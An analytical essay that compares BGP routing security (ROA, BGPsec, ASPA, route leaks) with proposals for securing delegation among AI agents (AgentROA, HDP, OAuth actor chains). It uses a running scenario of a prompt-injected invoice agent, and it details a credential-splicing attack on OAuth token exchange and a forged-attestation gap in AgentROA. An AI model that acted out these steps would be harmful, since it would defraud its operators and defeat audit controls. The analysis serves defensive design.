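Michalak calls the enforcement point a border gateway. When the payment agent tries to pay a supplier, the request first reaches the gateway, which identifies the capability involved. The gateway verifies the envelope's signature, checks the expiry time and the policy hash, and looks for the capability in the list. If the task has passed through several agents, the gateway also checks a signed record of each hop and refuses any hop that widened the scope. It then signs a receipt of its decision before forwarding the request or sending back a refusal.

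This is stronger in one respect than the BGP scheme it is modeled on. A BGP announcement carries no signature, so the attacker in the routing example could freely name AS 64496 as the origin. An outsider can't put Alice's firm at the head of a delegation chain that way, because the agent has to present an envelope that the firm signed for a particular agent and session. This requirement doesn't stop the invoice agent, which already holds authority under a genuine envelope.

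Schulmann and colleagues note that routers eventually fall back to unprotected BGP if the software that supplies their list stops responding. A similar problem arises when Michalak's gateway can't reach the registry of keys. The gateway may keep working from stored copies if it marks its receipts as "degraded", or the operator may set it to refuse everything. For a payment system, refusing is safer.

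The draft is unfinished, and parts of it conflict. In one passage, the gateway verifies the envelope against the agent's own registered key, and in another, against the key of whoever authorised the agent. Only the second makes sense, because otherwise a hijacked agent could sign itself a new envelope. The published algorithm stops an agent from passing on a higher budget ceiling than it received, but it never compares a payment with the ceiling or adds up the payments already made. An implementer who followed it literally would let the 9,000-dollar payment through. The algorithm also omits the limits on onward delegation that the text describes.

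AgentROA is not a standard. Michalak of Nivalto submitted it as an individual, and no IETF group adopted it. The last version, 01, dates from April 2026, and the IETF has listed the draft as expired and archived since October. Nivalto also filed a patent disclosure on it, which the IETF (2026) published. The draft is still useful because it states clearly what a ROA for agents would be.

### A signed record of human approval

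*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which centres on the person rather than the permission and ties everything a chain does later to one signed human approval. The token identifies the person and the session. It also states the purpose in ordinary language, along with optional lists of tools and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the chain may use the network. Each participating agent adds a signed entry summarising what it is doing. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can verify the whole record without contacting a server.

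The protocol guards against actions that no human approved. If a hijacked agent acts outside the chain, an auditor will find an action with no matching entry. If an outsider alters the stated purpose or replays the token in another session, verification fails.

Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP records the scope but does not enforce it, and leaves other software to compare actions with the stated purpose. An HDP token alone would therefore not stop even the 9,000-dollar payment. Dalugoda also acknowledges that the protocol does not prevent prompt injection. If injected text leads a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry with a misleading summary, verification still succeeds. The invoice agent could write "paying overdue invoice" beside the payment of 4,900 dollars to a supplier who is owed nothing. In the present version, all entries are signed with the issuer's key, so an entry does not prove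 which agent wrote it.

AgentROA's gateway can refuse a request, while HDP gives an investigator a record of who approved what. Both start with cryptographic signing, which is rare in deployed systems. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

### Alice's grant against the six attacks

Suppose the enforcement points in front of the folder, the mail system and the payment system verify Alice's signature and check every limit she wrote down, including the running total of payments. This is more than AgentROA's algorithm does. Suppose also that nothing else protects these systems, and that the invoice agent is following the attacker's text.

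In case 1, the payment system refuses the 9,000-dollar payment because it exceeds the grant's total of 5,000 dollars. The system must also keep a running total of payments, or the attacker could split the sum into two payments of 4,500 dollars. If that running total is correct, the attacker can't get more than 5,000 dollars out of this grant, however the agent divides the requests. This is the only one of the six cases that the signed scope reliably stops.

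**Case 2**, the payment of 4,900 dollars to an approved supplier who is owed nothing, goes through. The supplier is on the list, the amount is below the ceiling and the hour has not run out. Alice's grant doesn't include what each supplier is owed, so the payment system can't use it to check whether the payment is due. AgentROA would not stop the payment either. Its envelope has no field for payees, so the payment system would need a separate check even to enforce the list of approved suppliers.

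**Case 3, mailing the invoices to an outsider.** This passes too, because the folder's enforcement point permits the read and the mail system's permits the message. An AgentROA envelope can cap the sensitivity of the data an agent may open, but Alice's chain has to open the invoices to do its job. An HDP token can record that the chain may not use the network, but other software would have to enforce that, and it would also block legitimate mail to suppliers.

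In case 4, the invoice agent passes the task to a stranger. Whether this works depends on what Alice signed. Her original grant did not mention onward delegation, so nothing prevents it. AgentROA would make her choose whether to allow it. A limit on the number of hops wouldn't help much, because the chain needs a hop from the invoice agent to the payment agent, and the invoice agent could use that hop to delegate to the stranger instead. A ban on delegation outside the firm would work if the enforcement point can tell which agents belong to the firm, but it would only deny the stranger authority of its own. The invoice agent could still ask the stranger for instructions and carry them out itself, and every request would arrive under the invoice agent's name.

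In **case 5**, Alice's token is joined to a credential from Bob's task. Both signatures verify and each credential is within its own scope, so checking them one at a time can't reveal that they come from different tasks. Detecting the mixture requires a link between each credential and the one before it. A signature at the origin doesn't provide that link, though AgentROA tries to with its records of each hop.

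In case 6, the planner receives a false report. The report doesn't pass through any enforcement point, because it is a message and not a request to use a tool. AgentROA requires a signed record when an agent hands a task down, but not when an answer comes back up. If the planner acts on the report, the enforcement point receives an ordinary request from an agent that nobody has hijacked.

### Whether a cleverer injection matters

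Michalak makes a strong claim about prompt injection: the sophistication of the attack is irrelevant to what the gateway decides. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Every action that the agent can take passes through the gateway.
2. The agent cannot alter the gateway or the signed envelope.
3. The gateway decides by comparing the requested capability with the envelope, and never reads the agent's reasoning.
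4. Injected text can therefore influence only which request the agent makes, not how the gateway judges it.

The gateway will therefore refuse a request outside the envelope, no matter what text led to it or how clever that text was.

Premise 1 is the most likely to fail in practice. A gateway that covers only one protocol will miss an agent that runs a shell command, as Michalak acknowledges. The remedy is to route all outgoing traffic through the gateway, or to have critical systems such as payments refuse any request that lacks a receipt. Premise 2 depends on careful engineering. If both hold, the conclusion is sound, and a list of permitted capabilities has an advantage over filters that try to recognise hostile text, because it doesn't have to keep up with attackers.

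The same reasoning applies to requests inside the envelope. The gateway allows any request that the grant permits and refuses all others, regardless of the injected text. An attacker therefore needs no sophistication to get a permitted request past the gateway. Paying a supplier who is owed nothing and paying a real invoice are both requests for "mcp:payments.pay", so the gateway allows both or refuses both. The receipt contains a hash of the payment details, so an investigator who still has those details can confirm which payment the gateway allowed, but only after the money has gone.

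Michalak's draft respects this limit by defining the threat as injected text that causes requests *outside* the declared scope. The argument succeeds against that threat, but it doesn't extend to prompt injection in general. The gateway doesn't control whether the agent obeys the injected text or how the attacker chooses among the permitted requests, so the attacker's sophistication still matters for both.

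A signed scope limits the harm an agent's own requests can do. Through the invoice agent's requests under Alice's grant, the firm can lose at most 5,000 dollars in payments and the contents of the invoice folder, plus suffer whatever harm an hour of mail in its name can do. The false report and the borrowed credential can exceed that limit because they draw on the planner's authority and on Bob's.

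Alice could sign a tighter grant, just as Gilad and colleagues advise networks to sign only for the blocks they announce. If she listed each payee and amount, the 4,900-dollar payment would fail. But she would have to read the invoices first, which is the work she wanted to hand over. Networks have the same problem when they hire a company to absorb floods of hostile traffic. During an attack, the company has to announce part of the customer's address block at once. A new ROA takes 60 to 120 minutes to have an effect, by Chung's measurements, so the customer signs one in advance. Until an attack comes, the company doesn't announce that part of the block, and a hijacker can announce it with the company's number at the origin. Similarly, Alice's grant is too broad because she has to sign it before anyone has worked out which suppliers the firm owes.

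## Proving which agents handled the task

Path authenticity is proof that the recorded parties handled a route or task in the recorded order. Alice's signature shows only that she started a task with a given scope, not that a request came through the planner and the invoice agent. An attacker could have assembled the request from pieces of two people's tasks, as in case 5. The usual remedy is for each party to sign the step it adds. BGPsec is a detailed standard for doing this in internet routing.

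### How BGPsec signs each step

Lepinski and Sriram (2017), in *BGPsec Protocol Specification*, replaced the plain list of AS numbers in a route announcement with a list in which every entry has a signature. Take the organisation that runs AS 64496 and holds the block 192.168.0.0/16. It sends its route to AS 64497, which passes it to AS 64498, which passes it to AS 64499. The three networks on the path sign as follows:

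| Signer | Sends the route to | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| AS 64496 | AS 64497 | The address block, the signer's own entry and the number 64497 |
| AS 64497 | AS 64498 | The block, both entries so far, the first signature and the number 64498 |
| AS 64498 | AS 64499 | The block, all three entries, both earlier signatures and the number 64499 |

AS 64499 checks the signatures from newest to oldest. For each one, it looks up a public key that the RPKI assigns to the AS named in that entry, rebuilds the text that AS should have signed, and uses the key to check the signature against that text. The text includes the number of the AS the signer was addressing, but the announcement has no separate field for it. AS 64499 fills in its own number for the newest signature and the number of the next AS on the path for each older one.

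This prevents cutting and pasting. Suppose the attacker, AS 64511, also receives the route from AS 64498 and wants to attract traffic by appearing closer to the origin. It deletes the entries for AS 64497 and AS 64498, keeps the entry and signature of AS 64496, and adds its own. The signature from AS 64496 is genuine, but it covers 64497 as the next AS. A neighbour checking the shortened path uses 64511 in that place, so the signature fails. If signatures covered only the block and the path so far, the forgery would pass, because the first signature would not limit which AS could come next. The forged-origin hijack, which route origin validation lets through, also fails because the attacker has no signature from AS 64496 addressed to AS 64511.

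This protection requires a network to prepare a separate signed message for every neighbour and every address block. As of May 2025, no network was running BGPsec in production, according to APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025), partly because of the processing required and partly because early adopters gain little.

Lepinski and Sriram define a signature as the signer's statement that it received the route with this path and chose to send it to the next AS. The signer does not vouch for the earlier signatures. A router that uses a route with a failed signature should still pass that signature along, because removing it would make the route look unsigned. An agent system that keeps signed records needs a similar rule, or a hijacked agent could hide a bad record by deleting it.

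### The history inside an OAuth token

Agents are more likely to meet OAuth token exchange than anything like BGPsec. An agent sends an authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for, and can add an actor token, which identifies who will do it. If the server accepts both, it issues a new token. Jones and colleagues defined a field called "act", short for actor, to record the handover, and each exchange can wrap the earlier record inside a new one. By the time Alice's task reaches the payment agent, her token might contain this:

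```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planner" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so the payment agent is acting for Alice, after the invoice agent and, before that, the planner.

The server signs the finished token, so any later change to the history would break the signature. But the agents sign nothing, and the server copies the earlier steps from whatever token it receives. Jones and colleagues let an enforcement point base access decisions on the token's main fields, such as the principal and the scope, and on the current actor. The enforcement point must ignore earlier actors, which they describe as "informational only".

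### Splicing Alice's task to Bob's

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026, explains how an attacker can produce a false delegation history without breaking any signatures.

The method fits case 5. Suppose Bob works in the firm's treasury, and his task runs from Bob to the invoice agent to a treasury agent. Suppose also that the payment system holds any payment above 1,000 dollars for a person to review, unless the treasury agent requests it, because Bob has already approved those payments one by one. The subverted invoice agent then does the following:

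1. It keeps the token it received for Alice's task, which names Alice as the principal and the invoice agent as the current actor.
2. It obtains a credential that identifies the treasury agent. It may find one in a shared log. Or the attacker may have hijacked the treasury agent as well, in which case that agent can log in normally and hand its credential over.
3. It sends both to the authorisation server, with Alice's token as the subject token and the treasury agent's credential as the actor token.
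4. The server checks the two signatures and finds both genuine. The standard doesn't require it to check that the tokens belong to the same task, so it issues a new token under its own signature.

The new token records a chain from Alice through the planner and the invoice agent to the treasury agent. Alice's task never involved the treasury agent, and Bob never lent it to her. But the payment system receives a valid token from a server it trusts and releases $4,900 without review.

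The attack requires five conditions. The system must record several hops in nested "act" fields. A subverted agent must work in more than one chain and be able to present the mismatched pair. The server must fail to cross-check the pair. Finally, something downstream must rely on the recorded history for more than logging. A firm that shares one invoice agent among its staff could easily meet the first four conditions, so the argument is mostly about whether the fifth holds.

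According to the write-up, people use the history of earlier actors even though the standard forbids basing access decisions on it. Auditors use it to establish who authorised an action, compliance reports cite it to show that a person was involved, and policy software counts the hops in it. Defenders of the standard can answer that any system harmed as a result has broken the rules. That answer is unconvincing for audits, because a record that attributes an action to the wrong agent does harm even if no enforcement point ever reads it. It also doesn't cover Alice's spliced token, where the false entry is the current actor, which enforcement points are supposed to consider.

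A second objection is that OAuth assumes a trustworthy authorisation server. But the server in this attack is honest and follows the standard, and the agent misleads it. When a chain crosses several companies, each server also has to accept a history from the previous server without being able to check it. The write-up cites a precedent, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from.

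The write-up argues from the text of the standard and reports no attack on a running product. It also overstates its claim that the recorded delegation never happened. The claim is right if the attacker has only stolen the treasury agent's credential, because the treasury agent took no part. But if the attacker controls both agents, the invoice agent did hand Alice's task to the treasury agent, so the record is true and the fault is that nobody had permitted the handover. Better signatures can expose a false record, but they can't detect that an accurately recorded handover was unauthorized.

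In a reply on the mailing list, someone working on a related OAuth draft for AI agents agreed that the gap was real but saw a practical problem with listing every permitted agent in Alice's token at the start. A planner often doesn't know which agents it will need until the work is under way. The respondent suggested returning to the authorisation server whenever a new agent joins. The server would apply a policy or ask the user, then issue a token addressed to the agent acting next. A later exchange would fail if the actor token belonged to anyone else.

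The address on the token would serve the same purpose as the next AS number in BGPsec. If Alice's token were addressed to the payment agent, the invoice agent couldn't combine it with the treasury agent's credential. But the invoice agent could still request a token addressed to the treasury agent, so the outcome would depend on the server's policy.

### Four proposals for signing the hops

The gap in the standard was already known. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Addepalli, 2026) proposed a tamper-evident list of actors one day before the date on the splicing write-up. That proposal has since grown into a larger one, and at least three others address similar problems. All are Internet-Drafts, not standards, and they differ mainly in who signs each hop and what the signature covers.

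*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a "delegation_chain" field with one record per hop. Each record names the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time. It can also include the scope, a detailed policy, a summary of the work and a reference to the principal's original consent. The authorisation server must sign every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign the same fields, so that a compromised server can't forge a delegation alone. The receiving agent does not sign, so a record can prove that the invoice agent offered the task to the treasury agent, but not that the treasury agent accepted it.

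In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), only the servers sign. The server that adds an actor to the chain issues a receipt for that hop, containing a hash of the previous receipt. The receipt should also contain the identifier of the token it was made for, which exposes a receipt moved to another token with the same list of agents. Receipts are useful when a task crosses several companies, because the last company's server can't rewrite hops that earlier servers signed. They would not prevent the splice, because a server that accepted Alice's token together with the treasury agent's credential would sign a receipt for the false hop and link it correctly to the others. McGuinness also allows a token to have receipts for only its most recent hops, and the receipts are not meant to prove what scope applied at each hop.

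*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) succeeds Addepalli's draft. It offers a "declared" version, in which recipients rely on the server's account of the chain, and a "verified" version, in which every agent also signs a proof of its own step. The verified token contains a running commitment, a value that each new step updates, so that nobody can later drop or reorder steps unnoticed. Each workflow keeps the same identifier from start to finish. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards the next hop, not when it merely receives a token.

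Of the OAuth proposals, the verified version offers the best protection against a splice with a stolen credential. The treasury agent can appear in Alice's chain only if it signs a step in her workflow, and the stolen token doesn't contain the agent's signing key. An attacker who controls the treasury agent, however, can make it sign. Prasad and colleagues also let a deployment choose whether recipients see the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Hiding earlier actors protects business secrets, but recipients then can't apply rules about the hidden agents.

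In AgentROA, by contrast, the delegating agent signs an attestation at each hop. The attestation names both agents and states the scope passed on and the number of further hops allowed. Michalak also requires each attestation to include a hash of the previous one or, at the first hop, of the signed envelope. The hashes link every attestation back to one envelope, so nobody can attach an attestation from Bob's task to Alice's.

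| Scheme | Who signs a hop | What ties the hop to its chain |
|---|---|---|
| BGPsec (Lepinski and Sriram) | The network that passes the route on | All earlier signatures and the number of the next network |
| OAuth token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | The server, with one signature over the whole token | Only the order of the nested entries |
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | The server and preferably the delegating agent | The agents' names, the times and an optional reference to the original consent |
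| Actor receipts (McGuinness) | The server that added the actor | A hash of the previous receipt |
| Verified actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | The acting agent, in addition to the server | A running commitment and a workflow identifier |
| AgentROA (Michalak) | The delegating agent | A hash of the previous attestation or the envelope |

### Whether the right agent signed

A chain of valid signatures can still be a false record of who handled the task if the wrong agent made one of them. The verifier therefore needs a signer-continuity check, which confirms that the agent signing a hop is the one that received the task in the previous hop. If the planner handed the task to the invoice agent, only the invoice agent may sign the next handover.

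AgentROA's published algorithm omits this check. Suppose an attacker has hijacked a calendar agent elsewhere in Alice's firm. The agent has its own registered key and finds a copy of the planner's attestation in a shared log. It writes a new attestation that passes the task from itself to an accomplice. It includes the correct hash of the planner's attestation, copies the scope and policy, and signs the new attestation with its own key.

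The chain passes the algorithm's checks because the hash matches, the signature is genuine, the scope is no wider than before, and the policy is the same. The gateway accepts it, although the planner chose the invoice agent and never dealt with the calendar agent. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the agent making the request is the last one named in the chain, so the calendar agent wouldn't need another agent to collude with it.

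Each attestation names both agents, so one extra comparison per hop would catch this. A careful programmer might add the comparison unprompted, but the official algorithm still lacks it because Michalak published no later version.

Lepinski and Sriram's BGPsec specification requires that the key belong to the AS in the entry, and that this AS be the one the previous signer was addressing. Programmers can still leave these checks out. In a report for APNIC, SIDN Labs, the research group of the Dutch domain name registry, describes testing five software routers by sending them announcements signed with the wrong private key. A version of the FRR router accepted a signature made with any key in the RPKI data, even if the key didn't belong to the network in the entry. Any network with a registered key could therefore have signed in another network's name. The researchers couldn't establish whether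 a second router, ExaBGP-SRx, validated signatures at all.

Tests that use only honest chains would miss both errors, because in an honest chain the right agent always signs. A developer has to test with a valid signature from the wrong agent.

### A true record of a hijacked agent

Even a flawless path check doesn't stop a subverted agent from signing its own hop correctly. In case 2, the invoice agent tells the payment agent to pay 4,900 dollars to a supplier who is owed nothing. The task went from Alice to the planner, then the invoice agent, then the payment agent, and each of them signed its own step with its own key, in the right order. All the schemes in the table would correctly accept this chain, because it is authentic.

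The designers of these schemes mostly acknowledge that a signature doesn't show whether the signer acted well. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of what agents send one another from the scope of their draft. A BGPsec signature shows that a network chose to pass a route on, but not that the choice was good. A deceived person's signature has the same limit, but people tend to notice an odd request, while a hijacked model may have no sign that anything is wrong.

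Signed paths also omit influence that travels outside the protocol. Lepinski and Sriram describe two colluding networks that are not neighbours. One sends the other a signed announcement through a private tunnel. The other signs it and passes it on, so the path shows a direct link between them. They consider detecting this to be beyond BGPsec. In an agent chain, the signed record can omit a whole party, such as the stranger in case 4 who only sends the invoice agent instructions.

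### Evidence after the harm

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses investigations after an incident. Investigators want to know which company's agent released the harmful output and whether the company above it in the chain approved the handover. Liu and Yu keep a separate signed record to answer each question.

The first record covers outputs. The software that hosts an agent hashes everything the agent releases and signs the hash, together with the time, an expiry date and a single-use number. The model never holds the signing key or fills in the signed fields, so injected text can change what the agent writes but can't make the host record anything other than what the agent released, as long as the host software is sound.

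The second record covers handovers. Liu and Yu first show that if each agent signs only its own identity, someone can remove an agent from the middle of the chain and every remaining signature will still verify. Adding a hash of the parent's record prevents this as long as all the keys are safe. But an attacker who steals the receiving company's key can sign a new record that names any parent whose record is visible, without that parent's agreement.

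Their remedy is for both companies to sign each handover between them. An attacker who has only the receiving company's key can then no longer invent a parent. An attacker with both keys still can, and an attacker with one company's key can rewrite handovers within that company. A subverted parent can also approve a handover it shouldn't, so the second signature protects the agents above a hijacked one better than those below it.

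Liu and Yu tested their verifier on 27,000 altered chains, and it rejected them all. This shows that the verifier follows its rules on the kinds of alteration they thought of, but it doesn't rule out other attacks. The records added little time in a small test with a real language model, where tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with co-signed records and 771 with no records. Much of that difference is probably noise, because a simpler scheme with one signature per handover took 826 milliseconds and each group had only 30 tasks. The larger drawback is that the parent company must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it doesn't answer.

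These records would let Alice's firm identify the agent at fault. Suppose an accountant notices the 4,900-dollar payment a day later. The firm can follow the signed chain from the payment agent back to the invoice agent. If it has kept the messages, it can use their hashes to confirm that the planner asked for payment of outstanding invoices and that the invoice agent ordered a payment no invoice supports. The fault therefore entered at the invoice agent, and the firm has no reason to suspect the planner or the payment agent.

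Signed outputs also help in case 6, although no path check prevents it. If the invoice agent falsely reports that a supplier has changed its bank details, the agent's host signs that report like any other output. The planner may still act on it, but the firm can later prove where the false details came from.

The records can't establish why the invoice agent went wrong. An injected paragraph, an ordinary model error and a dishonest operator would all leave the same signatures. The firm can find the hostile invoice only if it also kept what the agent read, because a hash can only confirm a text that somebody still has.

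### Revocation and token lifetime

Attribution lets the firm revoke the invoice agent's credentials and keep the other agents running. Without it, the firm would have to shut down the whole chain or guess which agent to revoke. In Liu and Yu's tests on Amazon's cloud, the verifier rejected records signed with a revoked key. But their prototype doesn't send revocations from one verifier to another, so each company would have to learn of the problem separately. Michalak proposes that a central registry publish numbered updates to a revocation list. Gateways could then fetch only the latest changes and refuse any envelope whose identifier or signing key is on the list.

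OAuth token exchange makes revocation harder because, as Jones and colleagues specify it, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Alice's firm revokes her original token, tokens that agents already obtained in exchange for it may keep working unless the firm's own system passes the revocation on. BGPsec, by contrast, requires routers to recheck every stored route that depends on another router's certificate when that certificate becomes invalid.

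If revocation doesn't reach a token, an attacker can use it until it expires. Suppose the firm cuts off the invoice agent D minutes after the hijack, and each token lasts L minutes. The agent may have obtained its last token just before the cut-off, so the misuse can continue for up to D + L minutes. If the firm takes 20 minutes to react, one-hour tokens allow up to 80 minutes of misuse, half-hour tokens allow 50, and one-minute tokens, which Jones and colleagues use in one of their examples, allow 21. Once tokens last much less than the firm's reaction time, faster detection helps more than shorter tokens.

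This calculation assumes that the agent can keep renewing its tokens until the cut-off. Alice meant her grant to last an hour, but the standard doesn't require a new token to expire with the old one. At minute 59, the invoice agent could exchange its token for another that lasts an hour, then do the same again. The server has to prevent this by ensuring that no new token expires later than the original grant. Then all authority derived from Alice's grant ends after an hour, even if nobody has noticed the hijack.

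BGPsec signatures, for example, have no short expiry and remain valid until the certificate behind them expires or is revoked. A malicious network can therefore replay a route that the origin has since withdrawn. The remedy is for networks to replace their certificates and keys.

Short lifetimes work best against slow harm, such as a stream of fraudulent emails in the firm's name. They do little about a payment, which an agent can order in a second, so Alice's 5,000-dollar limit protects the firm much better there than her one-hour limit.

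## Authentic paths that break the rules

A path policy defines what each party may pass and to whom. A network can break this policy and still record its part in the path truthfully, so neither an origin check nor a chain of signatures detects the breach. In routing, the result is called a route leak. Engineers disagreed for years about whether path security should cover route leaks.

### A leak with valid signatures

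*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a leak as the propagation of routing announcements "beyond their intended scope", in violation of the policy of the receiver, the sender or a network earlier in the path. In four of the six types it describes, a network passes a provider's or peer's route to another provider or peer. In the fifth, a network announces someone else's address block as its own, and in the sixth, it announces small internal blocks that it never meant to publish.

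The simplest type is the hairpin, in which a customer passes a route from one provider to another. The path that AS 64499 verified in the BGPsec example could be a hairpin. That route started at AS 64496 and travelled through AS 64497 and AS 64498. Suppose that AS 64498 is a small company that buys internet access from both AS 64497 and AS 64499. AS 64496 also buys access from AS 64497, and the two providers are peers. The leak then happens as follows:

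1. AS 64496 announces 192.168.0.0/16 to its provider, AS 64497.
2. AS 64497 passes the route to its customer AS 64498 and to its peer AS 64499. It may do both, because the route came from a customer.
3. AS 64498 passes the route to its other provider, AS 64499. This is the leak, because a route from a provider should go only to customers.
4. AS 64499 now has a direct route through its peer and a longer one through its customer. It picks the longer one, because providers usually prefer routes from customers, who pay them.
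5. AS 64499 announces the chosen route to all its neighbours, as its own rules allow for a customer's route.

Route origin validation accepts the leaked route because AS 64496 is entitled to originate the block. BGPsec accepts it because each network signed the step it took. Traffic from AS 64499 and its neighbours now crosses the small company's network, and it still reaches the right destination if the company's links can carry it.

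### Three leaks and their effects

On 12 November 2018, the Nigerian provider MainOne leaked routes to 212 of Google's address blocks, by the Internet Society's count. MainOne said in a statement reported by Rappler (2018) that it had misconfigured its BGP filters during a planned upgrade. China Telecom accepted the routes without checking them and passed them on, and the Russian carrier TransTelecom probably did the same, according to Cloudflare's *How a Nigerian ISP Accidentally Knocked Google Offline* (2018). Traffic from London to Google could have gone through Russia and China to Nigeria. The volume overwhelmed the networks on the way, and Google and several other services had a 74-minute outage. The leaked path ended, correctly, with Google's own AS number.

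*Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes a leak that Cloudflare itself caused. Its engineers wanted a router in Miami to stop announcing the address blocks of a data centre in Bogotá, so their software deleted the list of those blocks from the router's export rules. Without that list to restrict them, several rules matched every IPv6 route that the router had learned from inside Cloudflare's network, including routes from peers such as Meta. The router announced these routes to Cloudflare's providers and peers for 25 minutes. The unwanted traffic congested the link between Miami and Atlanta, and at the peak Cloudflare's firewalls discarded about 12 gigabits per second of traffic meant for other networks.

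The Venezuelan leak of 2 January 2026 did far less damage but attracted more suspicion. CANTV, the state-run internet provider, passed routes from one of its own providers, the Italian company Sparkle, to another, V.tal GlobeNet in Colombia. This happened more than twelve hours before US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A security newsletter suggested that someone could have used the leak to gather intelligence.

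In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes thinks an accident is more likely. The routes led to Dayco Telecom, a customer of CANTV, so CANTV could already watch some of its traffic. CANTV had also repeated its own number many times in the path, which makes other networks less likely to choose the route. Cloudflare had recorded eleven leaks by CANTV since the beginning of December. Herdes suspects that CANTV's export rules check which address block a route is for but not which neighbour supplied it.

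A second analysis, APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026), traced one of the affected blocks through public routing records. The reported path was a variant of an existing leak and lasted about 30 seconds, while routes to the block were recovering from a brief outage. Neither analysis can prove what CANTV intended, but a path that was so brief and padded to discourage traffic would be poorly suited to spying.

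Many reported leaks, perhaps most, are equally short. When a network withdraws a route, routers elsewhere try one alternative after another, and some of these break the rules for a second or two without misdirecting any traffic. Counts of leaks therefore exaggerate the harm. But APNIC also cites Alexander Azimov, one of the engineers behind the later defences, who notes that a brief leak reveals a gap in some network's filters, and a serious leak could go through the same gap.

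### Whether a leak is an attack

The dispute over leaks intensified in February 2012, after Dodo, a small Australian provider, announced most or all of the world's routes to its provider, Telstra. Storey (2012), in *Recent outage in Australia affecting Telstra*, blamed the lack of a filter on that connection and Telstra's preference for customers' routes. Telstra's routers went down for 35 minutes, according to itNews (2012).

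Randy Bush, a routing engineer, opened a discussion of the outage on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list. Danny McPherson of Verisign replied that BGPsec, then still in development, would not have prevented it. He added that an accidental leak could also provide cover for a targeted attack. Bush answered that nobody had defined a leak rigorously or shown how to detect one unambiguously, so nobody could build a defence. McPherson couldn't see how engineers could discuss path security without counting such an incident as a threat. Bellovin (2012) replied that everyone involved in BGPsec agreed that leaks were a serious problem, and asked the critics for "an actionable definition" to build a defence from.

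*Threat Model for BGP Path Security* (Kent and Chi, 2014) excludes route leaks. The working group's charter covered only whether a route had passed through the listed networks and whether the address block was the one announced. BGP has no rule against leaks, and no published IETF document had yet defined them. A network's export policy is private, so an outsider can't distinguish a leak from a business decision, and Kent and Chi did not count anything that could be a policy decision as an attack. They proposed to revise the threat model if a definition appeared and the charter changed.

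Kent and Chi considered an adversary much like a subverted agent. A hacker who takes over an operator's management computers can change its routing policy, and outsiders can't tell that the change is an attack. If the operator's network signs its routes, neighbouring networks will keep accepting its signatures.

Critics on the working group's mailing list argued that a company that deliberately leaked one provider's routes to another to intercept traffic was carrying out an attack. McPherson, Amante and colleagues (2014) worked through such a case in *Route-Leaks & MITM Attacks Against BGPSEC*. The targeted provider receives two routes with valid BGPsec signatures, one from a peer and one from the attacker, and chooses the attacker's because the attacker is its customer. They also cited 9.6 million possible leaks since 2007, but acknowledged that the count probably included false positives.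 Their caution was fair, since APNIC found a leak lasting less than a minute in the same detector's records. Their draft expired without becoming a standard.

Kent and Chi had the stronger engineering case, because a router can't enforce a rule that nobody has given it. But the critics were right that excluding a danger from a threat model doesn't reduce it. BGPsec would have protected a network that adopted it from distant forgers, but not from its own customers' mistakes. One of the critics, McPherson, eventually helped supply what Bellovin had asked for by writing the 2016 definition with Sriram and other engineers. The newer defences express the missing rule in a form that routers can check.

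### A signed list of providers

An autonomous system provider authorisation (ASPA) is a signed list of a network's providers, published in the RPKI like a ROA. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a router uses these lists. A proper route climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between peers, then descends from provider to customer. A route that descends and then climbs again has leaked.

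The check treats a path as invalid if u + d < N. Here N is the number of networks in the path, ignoring repeats, u is the number in the longest climb from the origin that the published lists permit, and d is the number in the longest permitted descent to the receiver. If a network has published no list, the router assumes that the step could be proper when it computes u and d.

AS 64499 received the leaked route from a customer, so the whole path should be a climb and d is 0. It has three networks, which gives two steps to check:

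| Step | Published list | Is the next network a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| AS 64496 to AS 64497 | AS 64496 lists AS 64497 | Yes |
| AS 64497 to AS 64498 | AS 64497 lists only AS 64500 | No |

The climb ends at AS 64497, so u is 2. Because this is less than 3, AS 64499 rejects the route and uses the direct one through its peer. The leaker does not need to cooperate, because AS 64497, the network that supplied the route, published the list that exposes the leak. If AS 64497 had published no list, the result would be "unknown", and Azimov and colleagues recommend treating such a route like a valid one.

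If AS 64499 doesn't run the check and passes the leaked route to one of its own customers, the path then has four networks. The customer checks for a descent as well as a climb because the route comes from a provider. The climb still covers two networks. If AS 64499 has published a list without AS 64498 on it, the descent covers only AS 64499, and the customer can still reject the route because 2 + 1 is less than 4. The direct path, without AS 64498, has three networks and passes.

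ASPA also detects some forged paths, although nobody signs the path itself. The table again uses AS 64511, the attacker that falsely claimed a connection to AS 64496. Paths again list the most recent network first.

| Forged path | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64511, 64496 | The attacker's provider | Invalid, because AS 64496 doesn't list AS 64511 |
| 64511, 64497, 64496 | The attacker's provider | Unknown if AS 64497 has no list, otherwise invalid |
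| 64511, 64496 | The attacker's customer | Valid |

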